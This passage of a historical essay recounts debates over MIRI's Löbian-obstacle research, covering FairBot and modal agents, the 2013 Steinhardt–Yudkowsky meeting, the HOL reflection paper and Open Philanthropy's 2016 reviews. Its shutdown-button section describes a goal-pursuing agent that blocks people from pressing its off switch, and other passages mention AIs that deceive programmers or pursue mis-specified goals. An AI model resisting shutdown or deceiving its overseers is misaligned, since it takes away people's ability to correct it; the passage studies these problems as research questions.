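MIRI's case for that draft started from the problem Löb's theorem poses for purely logical systems. Steinhardt replied that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well despite the theorem, and that he had seen no argument that AIs should be different.

His other counterexample was program analysis, the field that writes programs to check other programs, for instance for reads of memory they have not set aside. Rice's theorem, a relative of Gödel's results, implies that no program can decide correctly, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. Analysts work within this limit by letting their tools decline to answer. Such a tool may prove that a program meets its specification, give a counterexample showing that it doesn't, or report that it is unsure. An AI whose analyser is unsure about one change to its code can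 try a different change. Steinhardt wrote that if MIRI thought undecidability would cause trouble for a human-level AI, it should at least respond to this literature.

A commenter who knew the field well objected that Rice's theorem constantly causes problems there. Researchers cope by building algorithms, and even whole programming languages, in which the undecidable questions can't arise. This corrects Steinhardt's claim that undecidability hardly comes up in practice, but his conclusion mostly stands, since an AI could restrict itself in the same way.

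Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of the result, but he thought Steinhardt had missed its point. He argued that nobody had a formal framework that captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", whether or not self-prediction is fundamentally difficult. He was optimistic that some natural framework does capture human reasoning, and if one does, there is something interesting that nobody yet understands. The aim was not to prove things about real algorithms, and any way of reaching justified beliefs would do, including generalising from past cases. He called his own work plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution.

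Another commenter asked why anyone should care, since people predict themselves by rough extrapolation rather than logical inference, and an AI could do the same. Steinhardt's objection was narrower. He agreed that it can be important to learn how people do something even though they can already do it. But human reasoning seemed to him so far from running into Gödel or Löb that the theorem was an obscure place to start.

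Christiano pointed to a real gap in the theory of reasoning, and Steinhardt did not deny it. Neither showed whether Löb's theorem is a good place to start filling it. That depends on whether the missing framework would contain anything like a proof system, and people's ability to reason about themselves doesn't settle this.

One commenter thought the comparison with people didn't hold for a program that rewrites itself. A person who wrongly predicts what she would do in some situation goes wrong only in that situation, so she gets by if she is right on average, but a program that wrongly predicts the effect of rewriting its decision procedure goes wrong in every situation that follows. Steinhardt had replied to an earlier version of this argument that an agent won't function for long anyway if one bad prediction can throw it into disarray. Both points are sound. The first favors making the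 agent's predictions nearly perfect, as MIRI hoped to do, and the second favors making the agent tolerate bad ones.

### Checking a new routine

Fallenstein called the example from program analysis "pretty terrible", because MIRI had never argued that undecidability makes self-modification impossible. Steinhardt responded with something more concrete. Imagine a program that runs in a loop. It stores a description of the world and a number, the utility, that measures how good the state of the world is. On each pass a routine named chooseAction picks an action, and the program updates the description and recalculates the number. Now the program considers replacing chooseAction with a new routine, chooseAction2. It wants to know whether the new routine will do better from some point on, which Steinhardt wrote as:

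> there exists N such that for all n > N, utility2(n) > utility(n)

Here utility(n) is the number at step n under the old routine, and utility2(n) is the number under the new one.

Fallenstein sketched why no procedure can decide, for every possible routine, whether it is better than the old one. Suppose such a procedure exists, and suppose some routine f is better than the old one. We can then write a routine that runs the procedure on itself, then behaves like the old routine if the verdict is "better" and like f if the verdict is "not better". The procedure's verdict on this routine is wrong in both cases.

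But the program chooses which routines to propose, so it can propose ones that are easy to check. Steinhardt suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and drawing an arrow from piece X to piece Y whenever some state in X could lead to some state in Y. This gives a finite automaton whose states are the pieces, and a computer can always work out which pieces it can reach.

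An invented example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. The utility is 1 when the level is between 40 and 60 litres and 0 otherwise. The pump and the drain are imprecise, each moving 10 to 15 litres per step. The old routine fills the tank until the level reaches 70 and then stops, so after at most seven steps it scores 0 for ever. The new routine fills when the level is below 40, drains when it is above 60, and otherwise does nothing.

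There are infinitely many possible levels, but nine pieces are enough: four ten-litre bands below 40, one band from 40 to 60, and four ten-litre bands above 60. In one step, a level between 0 and 10 moves to between 10 and 25, and a level between 30 and 40 moves to between 40 and 55. The bands above 60 work the same way in reverse. So every arrow from an outer band leads towards the middle, no arrow leaves the middle, and the longest route there takes four steps. The condition therefore holds with N = 7, and the program can switch routines without any theory of its own reliability.

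The check errs only on the side of caution. If the pump and drain could move up to 25 litres, one arrow would lead from the 30–40 band to the 60–70 band and another would lead back. The diagram would no longer show that the level settles, so the program would have to answer "unsure" even if the level always settled in practice. Steinhardt accepted that such methods are fairly weak, but pointed out that they had been very successful on complex systems. If they weren't enough, he said, the program could require every proposed change to come with a proof that it is safe.

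### The millionth successor

Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work began with the idea of requiring a proof with every change. Steinhardt evidently believed that a program which accepts only changes proved safe is itself safe, because a change proved safe is safe. Fallenstein thought this was good reasoning and wanted the AI to be able to use it too. But it is the reflection principle, and a proof-based AI can't apply it to its own proof system. The trouble with the idea is this limitation, rather than that it would reject some safe changes.

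Fallenstein argued that an AI would need that reasoning because nobody can inspect all its descendants in advance. Suppose that AI number 1 builds number 2, and so on up to number 1,000,000. Number 999,999 is much cleverer than the human designer and builds the last one on principles the designer doesn't know. The designer can trust number 1,000,000 only by reasoning that number 999,999 builds only safe AIs, because it was built by an AI that builds only safe AIs, and so on back to number 1. Number 1 isn't clever enough to foresee the details either, so it has to rely on the same argument. Existing verification tools prove specific facts, such as that a loop must end because a counter goes down on every pass. Fallenstein couldn't see how to extend this to a program whose distant descendants will go out into the world and use whatever transistors they find there.

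Suppose that the new routine in the tank example may later replace itself with any routine that passes the check. The nine-piece diagram then no longer describes what will happen, because nobody knows which routine will be running. Trusting this arrangement requires the general claim that any routine that passes the check is an improvement. Löb's theorem does not prevent this for a check as simple as tracing arrows, because Peano arithmetic can prove that tracing arrows gives correct answers. But this works only if the check stays fixed. If the AI is also to replace the check and act on anything it can prove, it meets the Löbian obstacle again.

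Steinhardt's method therefore suits an AI that makes all its improvements in parts that a simple, fixed checker can oversee. Another commenter supported this point with the example of a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may rewrite its own code, including the safety module, as long as the module approves. If the AI wants to swap a slow sorting routine for a faster one, the module has no reason to refuse, because the new routine doesn't touch the module and can be compared with the old one directly. Self-trust becomes an issue only when the AI wants to change the module, so the practical importance of the obstacle depends on how often a self-improving AI would have to do that.

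The commenter JGWeissman asked whether program analysis could let an agent predict that its own future decisions would be good. Steinhardt replied that analysers can run on their own code without anything special happening, and that the halting problem (telling whether a program will ever stop) is closely related to Löb's theorem. JGWeissman doubted that a way round one was a way round the other, because the person who writes an analyser decides what kind of proof it should look for and the analyser only fills in the details, whereas a generally capable AI would have to invent new kinds of proof and then trust them.

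Undecidability and the Löbian obstacle are related, but being allowed to answer "unsure" helps more with undecidability. A program-checking tool can answer "unsure" about some programs, and a programmer can usually rewrite these in a simpler form. Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that uses the proof system T has to answer "unsure" about "if T proves this, it is true" for every sentence that T doesn't prove. Rewriting the successor's code doesn't help as long as the successor relies on T.

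### Where they located the disagreement

Steinhardt said his real objection was the lack of concrete examples. He found the argument for studying Löb's theorem very abstract, thought it unintuitive that human reasoning would run into the obstacle, and held that good practice calls for real cases to motivate such work. He had not seen MIRI produce any, and all the cases he could think of, from his own research and his colleagues' work in program analysis, suggested that the obstacle didn't matter in practice. Fallenstein could offer toy models in which a logical AI has an exact description of its environment and fails because of the obstacle. But Fallenstein couldn't write down a self-rewriting general AI that meets the obstacle in the real world, because nobody could write down a general AI.

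That is a fair excuse, but it would apply equally to any claim about machines that don't exist yet. It explains why an example was missing but gives no reason to expect that one would be found.

Fallenstein expected the obstacle to matter because a self-improving AI needs to be very confident that its changes are safe. Fallenstein imagined a copy of Steinhardt's brain, running on a computer, that tried to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes, using careful but ordinary human reasoning to decide which were safe. Fallenstein expected the copy to end up broken or with quite different values, unless it realised that it couldn't be confident enough and made far fewer changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence in most of the changes.

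Fallenstein thought that ordinary human reasoning was too unreliable for the job, rather than subject to Löb's theorem, and that the one known method that might be reliable enough was subject to it. This weakens Steinhardt's point about people, because people predict their own behavior well enough for human purposes, but nobody has tried such predictions on a billion changes. It also means the obstacle depends on two further assumptions. One is that a self-improving AI has to approve a vast number of separate changes almost without error, and the other is that only something close to formal proof would let it do so.

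Fallenstein suggested that they might differ over what the existence of human reasoning implies. Perhaps Steinhardt thought that, even if human reasoning can't safely support self-modification, its existence makes it likely that some other form of reasoning can. This form would be more like ours than like logic, and Löb's theorem wouldn't affect it. Steinhardt said that this was essentially right, with some hedges, and was probably their main difference. Fallenstein thought such a form of reasoning was possible but not very likely, doubted that AI researchers would find it by accident, and so considered looking for something close to logic a relatively promising plan.

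Neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein had evidence about which forms of reasoning are safe enough, so their disagreement came down to intuition. If Steinhardt's guess is right, the obstacle is irrelevant, as he charged, but if Fallenstein was right, it was worth studying even though nobody had yet encountered it.

A minor dispute concerned how well MIRI knew other people's work. Steinhardt thought it was a mistake to work on logical uncertainty without knowing the literature or having experience with concrete cases. Fallenstein conceded that a July 2013 workshop had run into trouble because the group didn't know the philosopher Haim Gaifman's work on the subject well enough. Another commenter argued that MIRI was probably wrong about the value of the Löbian obstacle, since experts in AI and automated proof had ignored it or denied its importance. Someone replying for MIRI said that it had not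 yet published on the obstacle in a journal or conference, and that it didn't expect much interest because strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. A researcher in computer systems thought outsiders should wait a decade or two before judging.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Steinhardt also criticized results about programs that play games against each other. The draft, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, was by Patrick LaVictoire, Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff and Yudkowsky, and was dated May 2013. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago* recommended it to people who couldn't attend talks by Yudkowsky and Christiano.

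In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say that each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two sensible players who can't influence each other end up with 1 point each instead of 2. The draft changes the game so that each player is a program that can read the other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does well against copies, but it defects against a program that differs by one irrelevant character. If instead each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither may ever finish.

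The draft's solution is to look for proofs. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. MIRI called such programs modal agents because one can describe them in modal logic using the box from earlier, where □P means that P is provable. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with those that will cooperate with it.

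Two copies of FairBot seem as if they should get stuck, because each needs a proof that the other cooperates before it cooperates itself. Let A be the sentence "the left copy cooperates" and B the sentence "the right copy cooperates". FairBot's definition makes A equivalent to □B and B equivalent to □A.

1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable, so □A and □B both hold.
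2. Since □B is equivalent to A, and □A is equivalent to B, it follows that A and B both hold.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

So the proof that each copy is looking for exists, each copy finds it, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem stops one agent from trusting another in the tiling problem, but here it leads the agents to cooperate. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so proofs that FairBots cooperate help make their conclusions true. A proof that an action is safe doesn't help make the action safe, so a builder doesn't automatically get the premise of Löb's theorem.

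Steinhardt did not dispute the mathematics, and he found it interesting to formalise decision theory in terms of code. But he wrote that MIRI had invented this form of decision theory and nobody else used or studied it, so it was no surprise that new results came easily. He compared the work to inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties, which he had done for fun in high school.

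Christiano agreed that the work on modal agents was a toy problem on which people should expect fast progress. He said that, with a nice theorem at the end, it would not be a very unusual paper in theoretical computer science, except for its unfashionable use of logic. Muehlhauser said he had never offered modal agents as an example of an easy discovery that scholars had neglected. He had cited program equilibrium, the study of games between programs that can read each other's code, as a recent advance that opened up new lines of work. This also answers part of Steinhardt's charge, since MIRI took the basic set-up from existing research and invented only the particular agents.

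Later researchers did without some of the draft's idealisations. Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but in 2016 Andrew Critch, a mathematician at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if their limit is large enough. Caspar Oesterheld later obtained cooperation without proofs. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent against itself and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each run either cooperates outright or starts another run, so the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last run always cooperates and each earlier run copies that result, so both programs cooperate.

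The set-up has also been tried with real AI systems. In 2025 Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code. Some of the resulting strategies cooperated, while others deceived or simply maximised their own payoff. Steinhardt's comparison didn't allow for this use of the set-up, but the study gives little support to using Löb's theorem. A language model can read a rival's program and judge what it will do, much as a human programmer would, without searching for a proof. The set-up also suits the programs that models write better than the models themselves, since nobody can yet reliably predict what a large neural network will do by reading the numbers that define it.

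### Guarantees from proofs and from tests

Steinhardt had also argued about these matters in person. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysics researcher at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript and, once everyone was happy with it, a summary of the disagreements.

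Steinhardt thought that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees to hold as stated. After 1,000 independent draws of the same kind from a barrel, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. But an AI that has worked 10,000 times in simulation and then acts once in the real world isn't drawing from the same barrel. He called this a context change, and thought that becoming superintelligent would be a very large one.

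Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy as long as that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI was extraordinarily badly built, with a brittle picture of the world. Steinhardt argued that because the world changes all the time, a system that relied on such surface patterns would fail long before it was clever enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI's picture of the world was fine and that the programmers had misunderstood. False beliefs get corrected when the predictions based on them fail, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal.

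This is a good argument against relying on past behaviour, but it isn't an argument for proofs about successors. If the AI had proved that all its successors would keep its goal, they would have kept the goal of producing smiles. A proof helps only if the goal was right at the start. Yudkowsky accepted that someone would have to specify the right goal, but he guessed that this was about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI so that the goal would keep working through self-improvement.

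Amodei asked whether the difficulty of predicting a general AI should make people try harder for formal proofs or think more statistically. Steinhardt chose statistics, but Yudkowsky declined to defend formal systems as people then used them. He repeated from the tiling draft that first-order logic fits the environment badly. He said it fits transistors well, and that chip makers were using more proof and less statistical testing over time. So he would try to prove things about the AI's reasoning and leave its beliefs about the world probabilistic. Ideally, the AI would prove that it reasons by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. But exact calculation would take too long, and he thought even a proof about an approximation was probably out of reach. The most he hoped for was a proof that the expected quality of the reasoning improves, without an independent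 chance of error at each self-modification.

That is a much smaller role for proof than the agents in the tiling draft had given it. Steinhardt's objection, that logic can't handle the real world, doesn't apply to this smaller role. They still disagreed about whether anything at the core of self-modification has to be as reliable as a proof.

Steinhardt then asked why Yudkowsky cared about the Löbian obstacle. Steinhardt had supposed that any solution would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason as he had in June, that it was "crisp enough that other people can work on". He said the eventual theory of AI might take an approach in which the obstacle never arises, or the obstacle might have a simple solution nobody had thought of. He thought it would probably prove irrelevant, and called it sad but plausible that work on it would reveal nothing about how reflection works.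 He was also intrigued by Christiano's view that the impossibility of defining truth is an artifact of demanding infinite precision. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say several times that the obstacle wasn't a big one, and had taken him to mean that it was a small one. He now found that they agreed more than he had thought.

In one sense this exchange settles the charge of irrelevance, because MIRI's leading researcher had told his critics that the problem might well not matter in itself. He valued it as a way to begin studying reflection. But Fallenstein had argued that the obstacle mattered because a real self-improving AI would probably use something very like formal proof. The two people working hardest on the problem therefore gave different reasons for it, and an objection could refute one without refuting the other, which may be part of why the argument was so hard to resolve.

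### Reasons for doing technical work

Muehlhauser had different reasons for moving MIRI from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress and didn't expect anyone else to. He also expected technical work to answer strategic questions, such as how much more effort it takes to build a safe general AI than to build any general AI. His other reasons had little to do with the problems themselves. Technical work attracted exceptionally clever people more easily than strategy research did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. It also got much more attention from academics, and other organisations had taken over some of MIRI's earlier work, including strategy research and teaching people to reason better.

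Recruits and academic attention are worth having, but choosing problems to attract them favours whatever mathematicians enjoy. Steinhardt said at the meeting that people have different skills, and that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work. He also said he was much more excited about another problem, how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn what someone else wants. Yudkowsky could name other problems that nobody knew how to solve even with unlimited computing power, but none was as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

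Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt offered a program that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand instructions and stops as soon as it reads a 1. Yudkowsky said this was a property of the machine, and an intelligent agent running on it would build itself a new machine without the button. He wanted an agent that pursues a goal, such as making the tallest possible stack of red blocks, and still has no reason to remove the button, even though being shut down would leave the stack shorter.

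Steinhardt next proposed that the agent stack as many blocks as possible while always preserving the rule that it shuts down when a certain light goes on. Yudkowsky replied that this agent would put a hand in the way if it saw someone reaching for the button, and Steinhardt agreed. The rule requires the agent to shut down once the light is on but gives it no reason to let anyone turn the light on.

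Steinhardt thought the hard version of this problem was important but not the right one to work on yet, because it depended on other unsolved problems, such as how an AI should reason about an environment that contains the AI itself. Yudkowsky suspected that Steinhardt's real objection was that the problem wasn't crisp enough yet. Steinhardt denied this and said he would have looked at why the hard version is hard, picked a difficulty that mattered and had few prerequisites, and started there. Yudkowsky said that this was how he had arrived at the shutdown button.

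Their methods were alike, but the shutdown problem is easier to defend than the Löbian obstacle. Any agent that pursues a goal and foresees being switched off has a motive to prevent it, whether or not the agent uses proofs. A designer who solved the problem would also build something differently. Within about five minutes, the two of them had found a toy problem that Steinhardt accepted as relevant, though he doubted that anyone could make progress on it yet.

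Karnofsky thought that people would solve such problems more easily later, when they had better AI to help them and a real system to experiment on. Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too fast for anyone to use the better tools. The participants also disagreed about how AI was developing. Yudkowsky said that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around. Neural networks dominated AI in the following decade, so Steinhardt was closer to right about this. But Yudkowsky also predicted that developers would first find methods that work and only later try to understand them, which describes those networks rather well.

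The participants also disagreed about how to interest academics in the work. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain English description would be enough, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky called such people miracles and didn't want to rely on them. He thought MIRI had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else would take it up, and that stating the Löbian obstacle had been about half the work of solving it. This gives a small institute a practical reason to prefer crisp problems, but outsiders would then mostly see the problems that MIRI had found easiest to make precise.

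In January 2014 Steinhardt and Muehlhauser returned to the question of presentation, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised. Steinhardt thought differences in culture and communication separated MIRI from other researchers more than the length of its arguments did. To persuade them, he would point to the harm that badly engineered systems had already done and to the growing number of autonomous systems that people rely on, then say that somebody has to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted a piece along those lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited by that framing.

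## 2014 to 2016: the research agenda and its outside reviewers

In 2014 MIRI wrote up its open problems as a research programme. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) named three challenges in building a system smarter than people: making it reliably pursue whatever goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and ensuring that it lets its makers correct their mistakes. Nate Soares, the lead author, was running MIRI by 2016.

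About five pages of the agenda cover designing a reliable agent, two cover specifying goals, and one covers correcting mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that agent design raised the "largest number of currently tractable research questions". They called specifying goals vital but offered little on it beyond a review of early attempts.

Tractability was only one of the four conditions they set for choosing a problem, though a critic could take it as an open admission of the streetlight effect. A tractable problem was one concrete enough for immediate progress. The problem also had to be one that few people were working on, which is why they left out program verification even though they thought it crucial. Solving it had to help with aligning AI in particular, not just with making AI more capable. Finally, it had to be a problem that people couldn't safely leave to an AI. For example,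 it would be unsafe to ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design one that doesn't.

These conditions exclude many easy problems, but not problems that no real system will face. Solving a problem helps with aligning AI only if the problem arises in real systems. Soares and Fallenstein said they were studying problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, a premise that Steinhardt and Beckstead had disputed.

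The research agenda filed the Löbian obstacle under "Vingean reflection", its term for reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. It answered the complaint that the obstacle was an artifact of formal logic by arguing that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. That is true of the 2013 reasoner that could not be certain of its own accuracy, but that reasoner was also built out of logic. A footnote made the more important concession that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. The agenda proposed studying successors separately only because designers are fallible and mistakes there would be so serious.

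### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares defended MIRI's way of finding research problems in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), which he posted on LessWrong under the name So8res. He began by asking what nobody would know how to solve even if the challenge were much simpler. His favourite simplification was to assume unlimited computing power. He then kept the problems that were tractable, uncrowded and too critical to delegate.

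Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and you want it to make as much diamond as possible. You can define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but Soares pointed out that nobody knows how to write a program that would pursue this goal, however fast the computer.

People know how to write a program for tasks that come with a score. For example, if an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and marks the answers, the program can treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards the hypotheses that don't fit its observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain, and chooses the answers with the highest predicted scores. It doesn't need any information about how a hypothesis arrives at its predictions.

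The diamond program gets no score from the world for diamonds, so it has to look inside each hypothesis and count the diamond there. But each hypothesis is an arbitrary computer program, which contains nothing labelled "carbon atom". Any labels would also need to apply even after a change in physical theory, such as the discovery that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares thought most AI researchers were looking for practical ways to do what they could already do in principle, as in deep learning, while MIRI worked on what nobody knew how to do even in principle.

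Soares supported this with a longer version of Yudkowsky's chess analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before it. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly. Soares thought that anyone with only Poe's understanding was not ready to write a practical chess program. He also cited Alan Turing and Andrey Kolmogorov, who worked out the theories of computation and probability before engineers had much use for them. Soares cited only successes, as Aaronson did in his examples of replaced riddles.

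In the comments, Jacob Cannell suggested that assuming vast computing power might make the problem harder. Soares replied that one can always leave the extra power unused. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong contributor, answered that the assumption could still direct attention to the wrong place. He argued that a machine with unlimited power can derive everything from a single lowest-level description of the world, so its designers worry about what happens to "carbon" when that description changes. A machine with limited power needs several models at once and uses a detailed one only when the precision justifies the extra computation, so it has no single true model from which carbon could disappear. Its designers have to keep the models consistent with one another. Sotala expected ordinary AI research to solve that problem, since any generally capable AI would need a solution. Steinhardt replied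 "+1".

If Sotala was right, assuming unlimited computing power can produce artifacts of the formalism, just as relying on proof can. The objection shows that removing a difficulty can change the question being asked, but it doesn't invalidate the whole method, because the problem of getting an AI to pursue diamond remains under either description.

Cannell also thought that the best solutions in an approximate field are often too complex to analyse formally. Soares answered that the builders of expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could have said the same in the 1970s. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later found a principled way to reason with networks of probabilities. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were displacing them nearly everywhere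 else. This history suggests that researchers can build capable systems without the theory Soares wanted, but his concern was whether they could build safe ones.

### The file that must never change

Meanwhile, Fallenstein was working on self-trust in real software with Ramana Kumar, a major contributor to HOL. HOL (higher-order logic) is a family of proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. Their model problem was an operating system that may rewrite any of its own code, including the part that approves rewrites, but must never overwrite one particular file.

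The natural rule is to install a new version only when there is a proof that it is safe. Trusting that rule requires the reflection principle, which HOL cannot prove about itself because of Löb's theorem. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) obtained a version of the principle by assuming that certain very large sets exist.

An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite number so large that the usual constructions of set theory never reach it from below. The sets below it make up a miniature universe in which HOL's axioms hold. Standard set theory can't prove that there are any inaccessible cardinals, but logicians often assume that there are. Let L(n) be the statement that there are n of them, one above another. If L(n+1) is true, the sets below the largest form a universe in which L(n) is true. Kumar and others had already shown, as MIRI explained when announcing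 the paper, that what HOL proves is true in every such universe. A statement φ about programs and files means the same inside the universe as outside it. So:

> If L(n+1) is true, and HOL proves "if L(n), then φ", then φ is true.

Each application of this principle uses up one cardinal. An operating system that relied on a fixed number of them would eventually run out, as the agents in the tiling draft ran out of weaker systems. Model polymorphism, an idea Fallenstein had proposed earlier, avoids this by never choosing a value for n.

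A simplified form of the argument goes as follows. Let Safe(v, n) mean that version v leaves the file alone and so do the next n versions after it. The system installs v only if it finds a proof in HOL of this statement:

> For every n, if L(n), then Safe(v, n).

We want to show that the current version, c, satisfies the same statement.

1. For n = 0, programmers only have to check that c itself never writes to the file. This is ordinary program verification.
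2. For a larger number, m+1, assume L(m+1), and suppose that c replaces itself with v. Then HOL proves the statement about v, and in particular it proves "if L(m), then Safe(v, m)".
3. Since L(m+1) is true, the principle above gives Safe(v, m).
4. So c leaves the file alone, and so do v and the next m versions. That is Safe(c, m+1).

Every later version can use the same rule and the same proof system, so no version is weaker than the one before it. If some version overwrote the file, it would do so after a finite number of replacements. Anyone who believes L(n) for every n can therefore conclude that the file is safe forever. The people who rely on the system have to assert L(n), although the system never has to.

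In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's external reviewer believed this was the first system to support such towers of reasoning to any depth in a general-purpose proof assistant. Specialists already knew that some kind of layering was necessary, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for it in 2010. The new parts were the connection to self-updating software and the working implementation. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately.

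The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any actual self-updating program and had apparently not written a proof checker that could run inside HOL. Step 2 depends on such a checker, because the system has to recognise a valid proof before it installs anything. So the paper supplied the hard logical part of a safe operating system, but nobody could yet build one from it. The reviewer recommended a case study that would impress software developers who had never used a proof assistant.

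In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted this description. Kumar was leading the follow-up project, which had run into practical problems in HOL. Soares added that MIRI had no intention of building AI out of theorem provers. He wanted to check the theory by implementing it and to encourage program verification researchers to work towards tools that could handle systems that change themselves.

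### Two judgments, kept apart

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky directed, commissioned these reviews to decide how much money to give MIRI. Beckstead, who had asked for a concrete example in 2013, led the investigation. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty and one, the HOL paper, was about self-trust.

Eight of the twelve reviewers were outsiders, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The other four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, who was known for studying what happens inside neural networks. The advisers included two of MIRI's critics from the 2013 meeting and one of its former collaborators. Open Philanthropy published nine anonymous reviews, five external and four internal, of the three finished papers.

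It asked the outside reviewers whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they shed light on reasoning with limited time for deduction. It did not ask them about AI risk. It asked the advisers to judge separately how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own terms and how much such work would help make AI safe.

The HOL paper best shows why it helped to ask these questions separately. One adviser called it the most impressive piece of MIRI's work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. With a single overall score, Open Philanthropy could not have distinguished an impressive answer to an unimportant question from a weak answer to an important one.

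The other two published papers did worse on quality. They concerned questions such as whether the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, so ordinary probability theory allows only the probabilities 0 and 1, although a sensible person would say about 1/10. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a procedure whose estimates respect logical relations between claims and converge as it runs longer. One reviewer noted that its running time is double-exponential, which makes it unusable in practice. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could tell, while the procedure was running, how close an estimate was to its final value, so someone who had to decide soon would not know whether to trust it.

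The remaining paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, was about learning from patterns when the answers to harder computations take longer and longer to arrive. In this setting, no method can always keep up with the best of several forecasters. If the answer to question n takes about eⁿ steps to arrive, only about 13 answers have come in after a million steps, which may be too few to show which forecaster is best. The paper therefore assumes that one forecaster is already as good as possible and shows how to match it eventually. One reviewer said that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another found it almost self-defeating to use unlimited computing power to answer a question that exists only because computing power is limited.

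Sotala's worry applies here too, and is harder to dismiss. Soares replied that the existing theories of ideal reasoning describe procedures that no computer can carry out, so a procedure that a computer could finish in principle was progress. He agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. He was interested that the simple way of respecting logical relations and the simple way of learning patterns didn't fit together, and that trying to combine them had led MIRI to logical induction, a new and better method.

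Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that solving them would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought a version of the research could be valuable if done well.

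Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. One reason it gave the grant was that its own assessment might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these matters longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right goals, its habit of looking for ways that standard methods could fail, and its plan for new research on machine learning. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. So the grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy accepted MIRI's case for agent foundations.

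### Why the advisers doubted that the obstacle mattered

Both advisers who reviewed the HOL paper expected future AI systems to reason by methods that the obstacle doesn't affect. One expected them to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helps. The other thought the problem probably wouldn't arise for a system that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability from the kind of evidence people have about theirs. This adviser also expected that nobody would understand practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them, so people would have to test their reliability instead. But the same adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and warned that anyone who found the answer obvious had probably not thought seriously about MIRI's case.

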